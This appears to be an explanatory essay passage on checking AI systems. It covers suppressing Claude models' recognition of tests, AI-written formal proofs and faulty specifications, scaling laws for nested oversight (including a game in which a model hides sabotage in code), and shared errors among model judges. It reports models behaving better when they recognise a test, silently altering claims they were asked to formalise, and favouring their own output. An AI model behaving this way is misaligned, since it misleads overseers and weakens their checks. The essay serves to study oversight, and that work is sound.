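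A later Anthropic system card, apparently for Claude Opus 4.6, describes a similar experiment. According to an extract in a thread on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing the same kind of signal moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The altered model misbehaved more often than the unaltered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. Interfering with a model's internal activity could itself cause bad behaviour, but random changes had much smaller effects, so this probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

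Suppressing a model's recognition of tests can help with the problem of correlated tests, because it acts on the whole set at once. However, the method gives strong evidence only if the suppressed signal carries nearly all of that recognition. Sonnet 4.5 still mentioned the test in up to 40% of runs under some of the alterations, so even the higher rates of misaligned behaviour may be underestimates. Researchers also have to repeat the experiment for each new model.

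## Using AI to check software, proofs and other AI

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test gains no advantage from this when it writes a formal proof, because the proof's validity does not depend on whether the model knew it was being tested. AI systems have also become much better at writing such proofs. This is the strongest argument against the view that growing capability makes learned systems steadily harder to assure, since the same progress that makes models harder to examine may make many other things easier to check.

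### 123 libraries in a few weeks

The proofs for the seL4 kernel took experts 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In December 2025, Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) still treated cheap verification as a future development. About two months later, a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a common compression library, into Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. It then proved the translation correct for every input. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, calls this result unexpected.

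A much larger project followed in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large amounts of odd or random data through one entry point and check for crashes. Claude had to prove that no input could cause the failures each test is designed to detect.

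EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test more than a tiny fraction of them. The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of how Linux behaves.

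OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, including some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. Some of the proofs therefore cover repaired programs rather than the versions people had installed.

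The comparison with seL4 overstates what the AI achieved. seL4's developers proved that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires. Anthropic's property is weaker, because a library can satisfy it and still return a wrong answer, provided it doesn't crash. A library may also have entry points that no fuzz test covers. Most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first proof for a complete program on x86, which is far more common than RISC-V and harder to model. That project combined AI models with expert guidance.

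Even so, the effort required has fallen a lot. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. If all 15 people named on its article had worked full time for six weeks, that would be about two person-years, or less than one person-week per library. This estimate leaves out the computing and whatever the team had built beforehand, but the property was previously more than most of these projects could afford.

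### Why nobody has to trust the prover

The kind of proof checker Donaldson describes has a small core program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. As Kleppmann points out, a model that invents nonsense then does no harm, because the kernel rejects the proof and the model has to try again. A model that fails 99 times before succeeding uses more computation than one that succeeds at once, but its accepted proof is just as trustworthy.

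Formal proofs also help human mathematicians, who can't check every result they use and so tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. If a paper comes with a formal proof, they can build on it wherever it appeared, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

The kernel still has to be right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. A capable model trained to get proofs accepted might find such a fault where a weaker one would not, so the prover's skill still matters somewhat. The obvious defence is to run several checkers, which is practical because a kernel, unlike a language model, is small enough for a second team to write another. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about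 the distribution of prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines of Lean that no person has read, and six checkers accepted it (Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026)).

Checking can still take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to examine the 13 million lines. They did not fit in the memory of the author's machine, so Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, people took months to verify the 129 pages of Andrew Wiles's original proof. The machine-checked version is vastly longer, but people do hardly any of the extra work.

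### Proving the wrong thing

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't confirm that the statement means what its readers think.

A paper can come with Lean code that passes the checker but doesn't cover the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. It soon withdrew three papers over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. But for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

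Some mistakes in a formal statement are harmless because they make it impossible to prove, so somebody will notice. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a test in which a model had to formalise a deliberately wrong claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

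People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. For Fermat's Last Theorem this takes a moment, because Lean's standard library, which human experts check, already defines everything needed. Xena reports that there is much more to read for the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, and for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised. Software can require even more reading. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove that the messaging software Signal has several security properties, such as keeping old messages secret if a current key leaks.

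| Formal statement | Lines a person has to check or trust |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | over 10,000 |
| Security properties of Signal | about 26,000 |

The Signal proofs themselves run to 6.5 million lines, and not having to read them spares people 99.6% of the reading. At 100 lines an hour, a rate made up for illustration, one specialist would still need more than six weeks to read the rest. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions behind the classification theorem.

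The length of a theorem's statement depends on its subject, not on the prover's ability. But better provers take on harder subjects, so people could have more to check per theorem as capability grows, even though the work of proving falls. Shared libraries limit this increase, because a definition that experts have checked once can be reused in every later theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, the Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) want to build such libraries carefully, and fear that a rush to formalise everything would do lasting damage.

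AI can also write the formal statements, though not yet reliably. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time, so about a third of those that compiled meant something else. In tests on real software, leading models' specifications scored near 100% for syntax but around 46% for agreement with the code. In another study they cite, models corrected wrong claims, as with 3ˣ = 5, without flagging the change, and the models best at formalising correct statements did this most. If that holds more widely, this error becomes more common as models get better at formalising. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in experts being needed, but their examples are easy to check.

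Anthropic largely avoided the problem because people had already written the fuzz tests, and "does not crash" means much the same for every program. It also had Claude prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib meets an existing specification, the published standard for its data format.

### The prover remains unproved

A proof about libexpat is evidence about that library, but it doesn't show what Claude would do with access to a company's email. For some uses this is fine, since a buyer of verified software doesn't need to know whether its author was trustworthy. A model that only submits proofs to a proof-checking kernel hardly needs assurance. If it can also send messages or change files, those actions need separate evidence.

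AI can also help write tools that verify neural networks. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It is the AI-written program that came second in the 2026 verification competition, ahead of eleven others, including several that teams had developed for years. An earlier verifier from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh, but it ran without a graphics processor.

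Vibecheck lacks the protection that a kernel gives Claude's software proofs. The judges can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, but when Vibecheck reports that a property holds, they have to rely on a program that an AI wrote. The scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues describe discourage guessing, because a correct answer earns 10 points and one that the judges find to be wrong loses 150. If the judges caught every error, answering would raise a verifier's expected score only when its answer was more than 94% likely to be correct. But they can miss a false proof, as they may have done with some of ACT's, so Vibecheck's second place is good evidence that it is useful but weaker evidence that its proofs are sound. The networks in the competition are also much smaller than the model that wrote Vibecheck.

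Most of what people ask of AI has no formal statement to check. Claude Mythos Preview identified more than 23,000 potential security flaws in open-source software, according to Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects*. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, about 8%, and confirmed 1,726, or about 91% of those reviewed. That left more than 21,000 reports for people to examine.

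### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

If people can't keep up with such a queue, another AI could do the checking. Developers might trust an older, weaker model for this because they know it well. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees.

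They treated oversight as a contest and scored it with Elo ratings, as in chess. With a rating gap of D points, the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Two players with equal Elo ratings each win half the time. The weaker player wins 24% of the time when the gap is 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

A model's general rating may not match its skill at oversight, so "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measured that skill in four games. In Mafia, players try to work out who is secretly working against them. In Debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge. In Backdoor Code, one model hides sabotage in a program and another tries to find it. Wargames is a simulated struggle for control. In each game, skill rose with general ability along a roughly straight line. The line was flat at the bottom, where models were too weak to play, and at the top, where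 they had little left to gain.

They then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. This can help if the overseer's job is easier than the deceiver's. For example, if overseers have an advantage worth 400 points and the system is rated 400 points higher than the trusted model, checking it directly succeeds half the time. Adding one intermediate model splits the gap into two of 200 points. Each check then succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Further steps lower the overall success rate, to 56% with three and 52% with four, because there are more chances to fail.

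At a gap of 400 points, nested oversight succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fell further when the system being overseen was stronger.

The estimates depend on harsh assumptions: the stronger system always tries to win, a single defeat at any step counts as total failure, and one number represents each model's general ability. In practice an overseer could have more time, or tools for reading the other model's internal activity, which would improve its chances. Party games are also very different from reviewing an agent's work.

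In these results, successful oversight depends mainly on the gap in capability between the overseer and the system it checks. Where the lines have the same slope for both, an overseer that improves as fast as the system does no worse, however capable both become. Oversight gets harder when trusted models fall behind the newest ones, or when the overseer is a person, whose abilities don't improve with each new model.

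### Models that share mistakes

Using many overseers can make up for the weakness of each one, but this works well only if they fail independently. The aircraft engineers' voting programs did not fail independently, and language models don't seem to either.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Plain agreement is misleading, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

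similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent (both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%). If they instead agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. The second model, used as a checker, would then miss 55% of the first one's mistakes instead of 10%, even though its own accuracy is still 90%.

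Goel and colleagues found that, across many published models, mistakes became more alike as capability rose. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. This is direct evidence that using one model to check another becomes less effective as capability grows. Part of the trend could come from errors in the tests' answer keys, because two excellent models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. But models trained on similar text by similar methods probably also share real blind spots, which a developer could reduce by choosing a checker that was trained differently.

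Epoch AI found a related bias when it tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. People graded the results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's capability index. If the models had graded themselves, Epoch might have missed much of this. An earlier round included tasks such as graphic design and research planning, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that such evaluations take more work than most standard benchmarks.

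### Does checking have to stay human?

The economic model of Catalini and colleagues assumes that it does, so automation keeps getting cheaper while verification does not. Take an invented task worth $100 to a company, with a human check that always costs $80:

| Cost to automate | Cost with a human check | Checking as share of cost | Profit with check | Profit without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
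| $200 | $280 | 29% | −$180 | −$100 |
| $50 | $130 | 62% | −$30 | $50 |
| $1 | $81 | 99% | $19 | $99 |

In the second row, the company makes money only if it skips the check. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for this region, where automation is affordable but verification is not. In the third row, the company can afford the check, but skipping it is still more profitable if somebody else bears the cost of failures. Checking grows from 29% of the total cost to 99%, even though each check costs $80 throughout.

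It also gives a reason why the $80 might rise. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and if AI takes over that work, fewer of them will learn enough to check it later. More capable AI would then make checkers scarcer, and so more expensive. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop, which they derive from theory and do not measure.

The software proofs contradict the assumption that people must do the verification themselves. People had to write and review the model of the processor and of Linux, but they did not have to read each proof. If that work took 2,000 hours (another invented figure), it would average about eight hours for each of the 239 entry points, or 12 minutes each if the team went on to verify 10,000. Human time per check can fall towards zero when many programs share one specification.

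Mathematics is an intermediate case. Nobody has to read 17.4 million lines to accept the Riemann hypothesis, but someone who understands the subject has to read the statement, and apparently nobody has finished doing that for the classification of finite simple groups. The assumption fits the queue of security flaws and Epoch's office tasks much better, because people still had to judge those results one by one. The evidence on shared mistakes and self-preference is a good reason not to hand all of that judging to another model.

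Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, whose results people can verify in seconds. With a proof checker, people can also quickly verify a program that would take months to review, as long as somebody can state briefly what the program must do. There is no such statement for a research plan or a legal strategy, so an expert still has to read it.
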